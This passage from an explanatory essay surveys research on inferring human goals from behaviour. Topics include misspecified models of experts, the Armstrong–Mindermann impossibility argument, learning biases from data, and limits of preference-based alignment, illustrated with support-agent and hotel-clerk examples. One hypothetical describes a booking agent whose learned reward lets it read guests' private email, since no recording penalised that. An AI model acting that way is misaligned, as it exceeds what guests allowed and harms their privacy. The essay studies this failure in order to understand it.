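Their experiments support the optimistic view within limits. In small grid worlds, simulated people overestimated their control over their movements or were too short-sighted. In a spacecraft-landing game, simulated players misjudged the engine's power or were still learning. In every case, small errors in the model produced small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers then collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early, and trained a policy to imitate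 them. The inferred reward steadily improved as the researchers moved the assumed model from a near-optimal player towards this imitation. But in all these experiments the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, so it could not include shaping terms. A company learning what its support agents value would have to infer far more than one number.

### Biases the model leaves out

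Human biases are often too large to treat as small errors. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested what happens when an algorithm treats a biased person as a rational one who makes random mistakes. They used simulated people so that the true rewards would be known. To create the biases, they altered how a rational agent calculates the value of its actions. For example, they made the agent too optimistic, shortened its planning horizon or exaggerated its losses.

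Assuming Boltzmann rationality often led to worse results than keeping the initial guess about the reward. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the person values the small reward nearly as much as the large one.

An approximately correct model of the expert was often good enough. In many cases, the algorithm did much better when it knew the type of bias but not its strength than when it assumed Boltzmann rationality. It also did better than under Boltzmann rationality when it assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as steep discounting instead of a fixed horizon. These results fit with those of Hong and colleagues, since treating a systematic bias as random noise is a large error in the model, and getting the type of bias right makes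 that error smaller.

When the algorithm knew the bias exactly, it could learn more about what a person wanted if that person was biased than if they were rational. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers who had to merge between two cars, with four possible rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, and the algorithm typically gave the true reward a probability of 25%, no better than guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead ran off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the algorithm typically gave their true reward a probability of 50%. The algorithm must know the bias precisely to get this benefit, and a company is unlikely to know its staff's biases that well.

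Researchers have built some well-documented biases into the inference. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models hyperbolic discounting, in which a delay of d days divides the value of a reward by 1 + d. Someone who discounts this way prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, since 110/2 is 55. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, since 110/32 ≈ 3.44 and 100/31 ≈ 3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, the person switches to the $100. Exponential discounting, which the standard models use, never produces such a reversal.

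In one example, a person eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. The standard model infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as a random mistake. The model with hyperbolic discounting also considers the person's routes, and explains the doughnut visits as the person setting out for the café but giving in when the route passes the doughnut shop. This model gives a probability of only 0.59 that the person prefers the café, though the figure rises if we assume in advance that people make few random mistakes. When 120 volunteers judged similar routes, they also rated temptation as the best explanation. This suggests that people naturally make the same inference, but it doesn't show that the inference is correct about real diners.

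In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans applied the same idea to procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. After six days of delay, an algorithm that assumes rational choice with random mistakes assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finishes it, the algorithm attributes the whole sequence to randomness and returns to roughly its initial estimate. An algorithm that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring. If our support agent always sends follow-up reports on the day they are due, the company could easily make the first algorithm's mistake.

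An expert's false beliefs cause similar errors. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes the person knew this would infer that they like walking. Likewise, if the support agent keeps directing customers to a returns page that went offline last week, an algorithm that assumes the agent knows this would have to conclude that the agent wants the returns to fail. Evans and colleagues handle such cases by inferring beliefs and preferences together. This usually leaves several possible explanations. For example, a person who walks towards a closed noodle shop may have wanted noodles or may have been avoiding the doughnuts on another street.

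### The missing refund button

An algorithm also has to assume what else the expert could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper pack with more peanuts. An algorithm that assumes the shopper compared both packs infers that they prefer flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

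The support agent is in a similar position. A customer's parcel never arrived. The agent wants to give a full refund, but the software offers only two options, a voucher for half the price (VOUCHER) or an explanation of the shop's policy (EXPLAIN). The agent gives the voucher. Suppose an algorithm is deciding between two rewards. Under one, the agent gains 4 points for returning all of the customer's money and 2 for returning half, and under the other it loses those amounts. The table shows how probable the voucher is under Boltzmann rationality, depending on which options the algorithm assumes the agent had.

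| Assumed options | Voucher, if the agent wants to repay | Voucher, if the agent wants to keep the money | What one call suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOUCHER, EXPLAIN (correct) | 88% | 12% | wants to repay |
| REFUND, VOUCHER, EXPLAIN | 12% | 12% | nothing |
| REFUND, VOUCHER | 12% | 88% | wants to keep the money |

In the last row, the voucher is the least generous option on the algorithm's list, so choosing it looks like evidence of meanness. The algorithm infers the opposite of the truth because its list includes an option the agent lacked and omits one the agent had.

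Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated grid worlds, where a person demonstrates a route to a goal past patches of lava. They measured regret, the return lost by acting on the wrong inference instead of the one based on the person's real options. The mean regret was 0.23 when the best route was missing from the person's options but the algorithm's list included everything the person could do, as in the second row. It rose to 2.06 when the list also left out some of the person's real options, as in the third row. Each average covers only 24 runs, and a few very bad runs dominated the second, where the worst regret was 24.7 and the median was zero.

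Assuming the wrong list of options causes zero expected regret if the person would make the same choice from either list, and each list is equally likely to be the real one or the assumed one. This is because swapping the lists turns every loss into an equal gain. A refund button that is on only one list breaks the first condition, because an agent who had the button would use it.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a long list of options, which makes complete reversals less likely. In the table, adding EXPLAIN replaces a wrong conclusion with no conclusion, but more recordings would not lead to the right one. The agent gives vouchers in 88% of such calls and explanations in 12%, so it returns 44% of the customers' money on average. If all three options had been available, an agent who didn't care about repayment would have returned 50%. The reward that best fits unlimited recordings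 therefore subtracts about 0.36 points for a full refund, when the agent actually gains 4.

The mistake in the third row is easier to catch, because the first recorded EXPLAIN would be an action that the algorithm's model of the expert excluded. The mistake in the second row produces no such warning, but the company can avoid it by looking at the agents' screens, which requires no inference.

### Plans longer than the recording

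The weekly quota raises another difficulty that Steinhardt and Evans describe. People often act to achieve something that happens after the recording ends. Companies tend to have short records of many people, and long, complete records of one person are rare. When two people act differently, short records can't show whether they have different plans or are at different stages of the same one.

Suppose our agent stays on the line until the problem is solved in 90% of Monday's calls but only 40% of Friday's, because by Friday the week's average is close to the limit. If each recording covers one call and omits the running average, an algorithm would treat the two days as the same situation. If both days had the same number of calls, it would find a rate of 65% and infer that solving the problem is worth ln(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.62 more than hanging up. Monday's calls alone would give 2.20 and Friday's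 −0.41. The pooled figure doesn't describe the agent's behavior on either day, and it would mislead the company about how agents would behave without a quota.

Longer records can still mislead an algorithm that is judged by how well it predicts. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. An algorithm that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. An algorithm that correctly identifies the goal could predict all of them, but if it is slightly wrong about how the work leads to the goal, its accuracy may fall below 99%, and the worse account of the person's values then scores higher. A more detailed record might favour the right account, since someone working towards a goal does boring work in a particular way. Steinhardt and Evans accept this objection but don't find it fully reassuring, because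 language models based on grammatical structure long predicted text less well than models that ignored it.

### Stating how far experts fall short

Some of these problems come from assuming a precise formula for the expert's mistakes. Kim and colleagues' 2026 method needs only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short. Among the rewards consistent with all these limits, it picks the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline policy known to be worse.

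Kim and colleagues prove that their method can recover a reward that makes the best policy optimal even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy. The demonstrations must together rule out every seriously wrong reward, and the stated limits on the demonstrators must be true. They tested this on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew only one. They measured how far the best policy fell short under the learned reward. With one demonstrator, the shortfall was 0.39 for their method and 0.56 for maximum-entropy IRL. With twenty, it was 0.04 and 0.55. Maximum-entropy IRL barely improved because it favours whatever is common in the pooled data, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignored any given shortcut.

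A second test used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and five arithmetic tools. Each demonstrator used one tool correctly and made wrong calls for the other four. The learned reward had to score a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one. It did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five, while maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32%, worse than guessing. Part of the advantage may come from the additional information in the baseline. If the baseline makes the same mistakes as the demonstrators, those mistakes cancel when the two are compared, leaving what each demonstrator does well.

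The method still depends on someone knowing the limits. When they are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. This could go badly wrong for the support agent. If the company believes that refunds were available, an agent who returns 44% of customers' money falls short by 56% of the possible range under the true reward, which favours repayment, but by only 44% under the opposite reward. A limit of 50% would therefore exclude the true reward and keep the opposite one, and a limit of 60% would keep both.

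A second demonstrator could show which reward is correct. Suppose a supervisor has the same values as the agent but, unlike the agent, has a refund button, and so returns about 92% of customers' money. The supervisor falls short by 8% under the true reward and by 92% under the opposite one. If the allowed shortfall is 20% for the supervisor and 60% for the agent, only the reward for repaying customers fits both demonstrators.

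## Whether goals can be separated from irrationality by observation alone

Most remedies for a wrong model of the expert require someone to know how the expert falls short, and a hotel rarely knows this about its clerks. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no algorithm can work out both a clerk's mistakes and goals from recordings, even perfect ones, unless its designers add assumptions that the recordings can't supply.

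Suppose a hotel clerk confirms every booking, even for regular guests, for whom confirming raises the chance of the right room by only one percentage point. The extra turn loses the clerk one point. The clerk may value a right booking at 200 points, which makes confirming worth 0.01 × 200 = 2 points. Or the clerk may value it at 20 points but believe that confirming helps ten times as much as it does, which makes it seem worth 0.10 × 20 = 2 points. If the clerk exaggerates by the same factor everywhere, both explanations predict the same choices for every guest in every hotel.

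The two clerks still need different help. An assistant that knew the real probabilities should keep confirming for a clerk who cares that much about the right room. It should stop for a clerk who exaggerates, because the real benefit of confirming, 0.2 points, is less than the one point it loses.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is the planner, the process that turns a reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, false beliefs and bad habits. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, π = p(R), which is all that an observer sees. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that haven't come up. A pair is compatible with the policy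 if p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Because this planner returns π for every R, every reward is compatible with the behaviour.

The clerk might therefore want every guest to get the wrong room, but confirm correct bookings out of unbreakable habit. No recording contradicts this explanation, although it is absurd. Watching an expert in several environments can narrow down the reward if the expert is rational, but it doesn't help here, because the clerk's habit could include a fixed response for each environment.

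In terms of probability, an observer who wants to know how well a reward R explains the policy has to calculate

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. The calculation can't start without P(p), a prior belief about how people turn goals into actions. Suppose we think it equally likely that the clerk likes or dislikes confirming. Suppose also that a clerk always does what they like with probability q, and always does the opposite with probability 1 − q. Once we have seen the clerk confirm, the probability that the clerk likes confirming is

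½q / (½q + ½(1 − q)) = q.

After a million calls it is still q. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

### How badly an assistant could do

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved a lower bound on regret, the return lost compared with the best policy, for an agent whose reward signal may be wrong in unknown ways. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to an assistant whose only evidence about a person's goals is the person's behaviour. Whatever the assistant does, its regret under some possible reward is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

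The proof pairs each reward with its negative. It then takes the reward R with the largest gap between the best return, M, and the worst, m. If the assistant's policy earns V under R, its regret is M − V. If the true reward is −R instead, the best return is −m and the assistant earns −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more.

Suppose an assistant makes a single choice, and either CONFIRM is worth 1 and BOOK −1, or the reverse. If it confirms, its regret is 0 or 2. If it flips a coin, its expected regret is 1 in both cases, which is half the maximum. No strategy has a lower worst-case expected regret than the coin flip, however many recordings the assistant has studied. This bound applies only to the worst case, though, and an assistant with sensible assumptions may do much better.

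### Three explanations of a clerk who always confirms

Armstrong and Mindermann mainly argue that a preference for simpler explanations, known as Occam's razor, doesn't help here, although it usually makes results like these less of a problem. They start with three explanations that can fit any policy. The table applies them to the clerk who always confirms, and adds what an assistant would do if it maximised the inferred reward.

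| Explanation | Planner | Reward | The assistant would |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal, only a fixed habit | confirms whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | do anything at all |
| A wish to do exactly what was done | picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for CONFIRM, 0 for BOOK | always confirm |
| A wish for the opposite | picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for CONFIRM, 0 for BOOK | always book at once |

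Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. They show that all three explanations are close to the simplest possible:

1. Take the simplest pair that is compatible with the policy. One short instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, turns this pair into the policy. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the pair.
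2. A few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three explanations. For the fixed habit, they need only output the policy whatever the reward, and set the reward to zero.
3. Each of the three explanations is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

If the simplest pair took a million bits and the extra code took 500, none of the three would need more than 1,000,500 bits.

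Suppose the sensible explanation is that the clerk wants guests to get the right room and pursues this imperfectly. Reversing both the goal and the planner gives another explanation, in which the clerk wants guests to get the wrong room and is terrible at arranging it. The two reversals cancel, so this explanation also fits the behaviour, and the two descriptions differ in length by little more than two minus signs.

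### The step without a proof

Armstrong and Mindermann prove everything up to this point, given a programming language that can express the extra steps briefly. But explanations close to the minimum length can still differ greatly in probability under Occam's razor. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each additional bit, so an explanation even 500 bits shorter than another would be overwhelmingly more probable. If the sensible explanation were also the shortest way to generate the clerk's behaviour, it would be more probable under this prior than the three strange ones.

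The conclusion therefore depends on a further claim, that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and support it with mostly qualitative arguments:

- A sensible explanation has to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation would have to account for that difference.
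- Judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and individuals, and even the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument. Choosing one set of judgements adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain.
- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to read people's goals from their behaviour for a very long time, without success.

The argument from detail is weaker than it looks, because human behaviour is itself complex. Any program that reproduces it has to generate the chocolate and wine results, so the sensible explanation could be very long and still be the shortest available. The argument from failure would also have counted against physics for most of its history.

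The argument from varying judgements is stronger. If 1,024 ways of dividing the same behaviour into goals and mistakes were equally natural, picking one would take ten extra bits. The brain may also have no separate part that holds a reward. In that case, the shortest program for a person's behaviour wouldn't contain one, and someone would have to add the division into goals and mistakes afterwards. These points make the conjecture plausible, but it remains unproved.

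The choice of programming language matters too. The lengths of programs in two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them, but this constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is simply the symbol "0", and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Even ordinary choices can affect the comparison between an explanation and its mirror image. A clerk who pursues a goal takes less code to describe than one who avoids it if the language has a built-in command for finding the largest value, but more if the built-in command finds the smallest. Enough data can outweigh the choice of language when scientists compare theories that make different predictions, but these explanations all predict the same behaviour, so no amount of data can outweigh it here.

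Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't remove the problem. If we also count running time, the fixed habit still does well, because running it takes no longer than running the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three explanations in the table, but a mixture could still pass by treating behavior in some situations as habit and in others as a wish to do exactly what was done.

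### Looking inside the person

An observer might learn more from how a person reaches a decision than from the decision alone. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob plays as if he has that hand, but Alice stays in. She may want the money and think, from the odds, that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, from his confidence, that he will win. If we could read her reasoning as a program, we could see whether it relied on the odds or on Bob's confidence. But we would first have to know what each part of the program represented, which is hard to work out for a human brain.

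In some cases, even knowing the full program isn't enough to determine the goal. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an essay that gives an earlier version of the argument, describes a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. Someone could describe the switch as brain surgery that overrides what the machine wants, as a release from an obligation that had held it back, or as a change in what gives it pleasure. Each description assigns the machine a different reward, even though we know everything about how it works.

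### Assumptions that people share

People do judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Hardly anyone would say that a shopper who bids more for chocolate after thinking of a high number has a special desire to spend more after high numbers. The impossibility result applies to people as much as to algorithms, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational. They propose finding a small set of these assumptions, building them into the algorithm, and learning the rest from data.

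This remedy is feasible because people share assumptions that designers can identify, but their agreement doesn't show that the assumptions are correct. If everyone assumed that clerks who always confirm are conscientious, they would all be wrong about a clerk who confirmed only out of fear of being blamed.

The assumptions needn't be detailed to be useful. In the calculation with q, the hotel needs only to believe that clerks usually do what they like. However, this belief alone determines whether the hotel concludes that clerks like or dislike what they do, and the recordings can't correct it.

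### Learning biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well a few weak assumptions could separate a person's goals from their irrationality. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and also either that the person is close to optimal or that the researchers know the person's reward on some of the tasks.

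The tasks were small grid worlds of 196 squares, with walls and seven squares that carried a reward. The people were simulated. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, planned detours to avoid them, or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each of these six types also had a version that made random mistakes, which brought the total to twelve.

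To represent the planner, the researchers used a neural network built to carry out an approximate planning calculation. They tried two methods:

- With known rewards, the network first learned to predict a person's moves on 7,000 grids where the reward was given. The researchers then froze it, and adjusted the reward on 1,000 other grids until the network reproduced the person's moves there.
- Without known rewards, the network first learned to imitate a simulated perfect planner. The algorithm then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's moves on 8,000 grids.

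Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. The score was the return from planning perfectly with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the best possible return. Averaged over the twelve types of people, the method with known rewards scored 89.5% and the method without them 86.4%. The same network scored 79.7% when it assumed Boltzmann rationality and 67.0% when it assumed perfect planning.

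However, the network was only an approximate planner. When the person planned perfectly, an exact planning calculation scored 98.1%, while the learned planners scored less than 90%. The exact calculation also did better for all five biased types when they made no random mistakes. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their fuller results are more favourable to learning than this conclusion suggests, because the exact calculation failed badly on some of the people who made random mistakes and averaged only 71.9% over all twelve types.

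The later *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids the approximate planner. It trains a network to predict reward directly from behaviour, using many tasks where both are known. On the grid worlds, the network scored close to perfect for every type of person.

They also tested it with a simulated robot arm that was supposed to reach a target. In the hardest demonstrations, the arm circled the mirror image of the target instead. On a scale where 0 means no closer than at the start and 1 means at the target, a robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.93, against 0.96 with the true reward. Methods that imitated the demonstrations scored below zero. The algorithm can therefore infer the goal of someone who consistently does the wrong thing, if it has been trained on enough examples of what such people wanted.

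Those examples supply the information that behaviour lacks. Schwarzer and colleagues used 1,280 training tasks in most experiments. For the harder job of picking up an object and moving it, the score fell from 0.78 to 0.02 when they cut the training data to 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each. A robot sometimes exploited errors in the inferred reward when the labels didn't cover the situations it might explore.

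A hotel could collect such examples by staging practice calls and telling clerks exactly what to achieve in each. It would then have to assume that clerks make the same mistakes in real calls, when their goals are their own. An experiment in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason for caution. Researchers told language models what to value, then estimated their preferences and decision errors together. Preferences measured in simple tasks did not consistently explain what the models did in more complex strategic ones.

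### Why better prediction isn't enough

Shah and colleagues also tried adjusting the planner and the rewards together, without first teaching the network to plan well. This removes the assumption that the person is close to optimal. The table gives the results when the person was a perfect planner. The predictions were for new grids with the same rewards but different walls.

| Method | Moves predicted correctly | Share of the best possible return |
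|---|---|---|
| Planner and reward learned from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Planner started close to optimal | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Exact planning calculation | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The method that came closest to the person's true goal was the worst at predicting the person, and the method that predicted best learned almost nothing about what the person wanted. Some of the low accuracy is harmless, because a square often has several equally good moves and the person takes only one. But a company that chose between these methods by how well they predicted its staff would have chosen the one that was worst at learning what the staff wanted.

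The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had anticipated this difficulty in his 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations, and using them to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considered even this version of the problem wide open.

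Christiano argues that if a company only wants an assistant as good as its clerk, an accurate model of the clerk is enough. To do better than the clerk, the assistant has to know which parts of the clerk's behaviour to keep and which to discard as mistakes. A more accurate model can't separate the two, because even a perfect model reproduces the mistakes. The model of the mistakes is therefore the most important part, and Christiano doubts that writing one is any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. Asking what the brain was optimised for doesn't help either, since the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what most people mean by their values.

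Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks in which people behave almost rationally and a simple model of their mistakes is roughly right. He gives driving from one place to another as an example, and designing a city or running a company as counterexamples. Confirming a hotel booking is closer to driving. The hotel can find out whether its clerk exaggerates the risk of a wrong booking by checking how often confirming prevents one. This works only if the hotel already assumes that the clerk wants guests to get the right room.

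### Whether language models have learned the shared assumptions

People often write about what others want and where they go wrong, so a model trained on their text might pick up their shared assumptions. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested this with 47 examples in which someone had chosen one of several sets of objects. Both people and language models inferred the chooser's preferences. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. It had evidently learned to interpret choices much as people do on this simple task.

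The same study found that this way of interpreting choices rests on a mistaken view of how people behave. The researchers asked models to predict which of two gambles people would take, in 9,831 problems where people's real choices were known. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff, but people's real choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.61 with the real choices. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, GPT-4o gave less rational answers, which were closer to the human participants' choices.

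Earlier psychological research had found that people also overestimate how rational others are. The models therefore seem to have learned the same mistaken assumption that people make about one another. GPT-4o is now old, and the study doesn't show how current models would do. Somewhat newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, made the same mistake in research covered by The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*. They played a game in which the best guess depends on what everyone else will guess, and they overestimated how strategically people would play.

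Liu and colleagues could detect the error in the gambling problems because they had a record of what people chose. No such record exists for preferences, so the researchers could compare the models' inferences about preferences only with other people's inferences. A hotel using such a model would face the same limitation with the clerk who confirms every booking. A model built on the assumption that people are rational would estimate that the clerk values a correct booking at 200 points. The hotel's managers might well agree, even if the clerk values it at 20 and overestimates the risk.

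## From an expert's task to human values

The hotel can get an agent that handles calls the way its clerk does without knowing how much the clerk values a correct booking. But if the agent will face situations that no clerk has faced, the hotel needs to know what people value.

An agent that can do more needs a more complete reward. Suppose an algorithm has learned that a right booking is worth 20 points. This reward leaves out nearly everything else that guests care about, but an agent that can only confirm or book at once will do little harm with it. Now suppose the agent can also read guests' private email, which raises the chance of the right room from 97% to 99%. Reading the email gains 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points. The learned reward has no penalty for it, because no clerk ever had the option and so the recordings contain no evidence that guests would object.

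### Narrow and ambitious value learning

In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* (2015), Christiano places the two kinds of value learning at opposite ends of a spectrum. In narrow value learning, a system works out what a person is trying to do now, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct errors that the person would recognise as errors, but it doesn't replace their short-term goals with very different ones. In ambitious value learning, the system tries to learn what the person wants over the very long term. If it succeeded, it could keep pursuing someone's goals after their death or, if humanity disappeared, rebuild the kind of civilisation we would want.

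The case for the ambitious version is that machines may eventually plan much better than people do. A system that only fixes recognisable errors would never carry out a plan that no person would have thought of. Rohin Shah, who led the experiments on learning biases from data, argues similarly in the 2018 essay *What is ambitious value learning?* that a system can do better than the people it learns from only if its utility function captures what they care about. Pursuing that function more capably would then make the world better for them.

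Christiano considers this very hard. It requires answering questions that people are unsure or inconsistent about, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's. It also requires extending those answers to unfamiliar matters, like population ethics or technologies that don't exist yet. He doubts that "what I want" has a single meaning in many of these cases.

He also thinks that narrow value learning could take us further than it seems, for three reasons:

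- People have clear instrumental goals, such as staying in control of their AI systems, gaining resources and understanding the world better. A system could pursue these with all its ingenuity without knowing what people ultimately want.
- A system that understands someone's short-term aims could help them deliberate with fewer mistakes. Their values could then be defined as whatever they would endorse after a long period of such deliberation.
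- People working with capable assistants may be able to form very sophisticated plans themselves, in which case help with short-term goals is enough.

The first of these still depends on a reliable concept of "control", which expert transcripts teach poorly because a booking clerk never has to decide whether a machine is still under human control. Christiano wrote that the relationship between narrow value learning and the control of very capable systems was not well understood.

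### Choices as evidence of preferences

Economists have long inferred goals from behaviour. According to the theory of revealed preference, someone who chooses x when y was available prefers x to y. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy certain consistency axioms, the person chooses as if maximising the expected value of a utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces both IRL and RLHF to this tradition. Boltzmann rationality relaxes this tradition's assumptions by allowing for random mistakes.

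However, a person's choice can depend on their beliefs as well as their wants. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. Constraints also matter, as with the support worker who gave vouchers because the software had no refund button.

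People also act in roles. A support worker may offer a voucher because company policy requires it, while thinking that the customer deserves a refund. In the 1970s the economist Amartya Sen argued that people sometimes act out of commitment to a rule or to others, even when another choice would suit them better. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) cites his critiques of revealed preference.

An economist who wants to predict next month's sales does not need to know why people made their past choices. Those choices predict future ones as long as people's beliefs, constraints and roles stay the same. A system that is supposed to give people what they value has to separate the causes of their choices, because it may be able to correct a mistaken belief or remove a constraint.

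### What a support worker's transcripts contain

A company that records thousands of support calls collects a lot of information about how to do the job, but much less about what anyone values. The table gives invented examples.

| What workers do in the calls | What this suggests about the job | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read the order back and wait for a yes before changing it | Get approval before acting | Whether the customer would rather skip the check and save time |
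| Offer a voucher before mentioning a refund | Follow the shop's order of offers | Whether customers would accept vouchers if they knew about refunds |
| Accept free returns without asking why | Make returns easy | Whether customers would want this if they knew what happens to returned goods |
| Refuse to give out another customer's address | Protect customers' privacy | How much privacy people would give up for other benefits |

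Collecting more calls of the same kind wouldn't settle the questions in the last column. Customers talk in these recordings, but only the experts' actions serve as demonstrations, and people who are affected by the shop but don't call it don't appear. A customer who accepts a voucher also makes a choice, but does so using the information the worker provided.

### Why values may not fit in a reward function

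Researchers on value alignment usually work with preferences and say little about values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on the subject from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences in their place. The second figure is partly due to how they chose the papers, since each cited at least one of four influential works on training systems with human preferences or feedback. Still, the 94 papers are widely cited in the field.

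Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this substitution goes wrong in several ways. The simplest is that a standard reward depends only on the current state and action, so it can't reward keeping a promise unless the state records that someone made one. A language model's state includes the whole conversation, so the reward can account for a promise made earlier in it, but not for one a clerk made on the phone last week.

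A reward is also a single number, which implies that any two outcomes are comparable. Suppose a guest has to choose between a hotel near a sick parent and a quieter one where the children will sleep, and can't say that either is better. If the two were equally good, a small improvement to one, such as a free breakfast, would settle the choice. If the guest would still be torn, the hotels are incomparable, and no pair of numbers can represent that.

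An algorithm that forces a choice will miss this. If the guest picks each hotel half the time, Boltzmann rationality implies that the hotels have equal value. If one hotel then adds breakfast worth 0.5, the model predicts that the guest will choose that hotel 62% of the time. But a guest who is still torn may keep choosing each half the time. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes the preference data used for alignment because people generally can't answer that two options are incomparable, so a fully rational person can seem to be making mistakes.

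The paper's remedy is to give each outcome several numbers, one for each thing the person cares about. One outcome is better than another only if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. This represents the guest's dilemma correctly but gives less guidance. If hotels vary independently in two respects, one hotel is better than the other in both respects in half of all pairs. With five respects, this happens in only one pair in sixteen, so an agent would have to leave most choices to the guest.

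Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' main objection is that preferences aren't basic. People construct them from reasons, using concepts such as helpfulness, honesty or beauty, which both describe a thing and evaluate it. A preference records only that one option came out ahead. Without the reasons, a system can't tell how the preference would carry over to a new case. The paper proposes modelling a decision in three stages:

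1. The person evaluates the options by each relevant concept, such as price and convenience.
2. The person weighs these evaluations against each other, in a way that depends on the context and may leave some options unranked.
3. The person chooses an action on the basis of the resulting ranking.

In principle, an algorithm could infer the concepts from choices, as IRL infers a reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suspect that choices alone contain too little information for this, and suggest using language models' approximate knowledge of what evaluative words mean.

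Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for limited tasks in which people readily trade one consideration against another, such as buying groceries, planning travel and doing maths homework. Booking a hotel is usually such a task, so their objections apply mainly when someone treats the booking agent's reward as an account of what guests value in life.

### The norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with the norms that suit its social role, rather than with anyone's preferences. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what a person wants and leave hard choices to them. It would let their values change without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others on their behalf.

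They argue that existing methods already do something like this, although researchers describe them differently. People who label responses for RLHF usually answer questions such as how well a response follows the instructions. Someone can judge that a response follows instructions well without wanting it for themselves, so these labels are direct evidence about a standard for assistants and only indirect evidence about what the labellers value.

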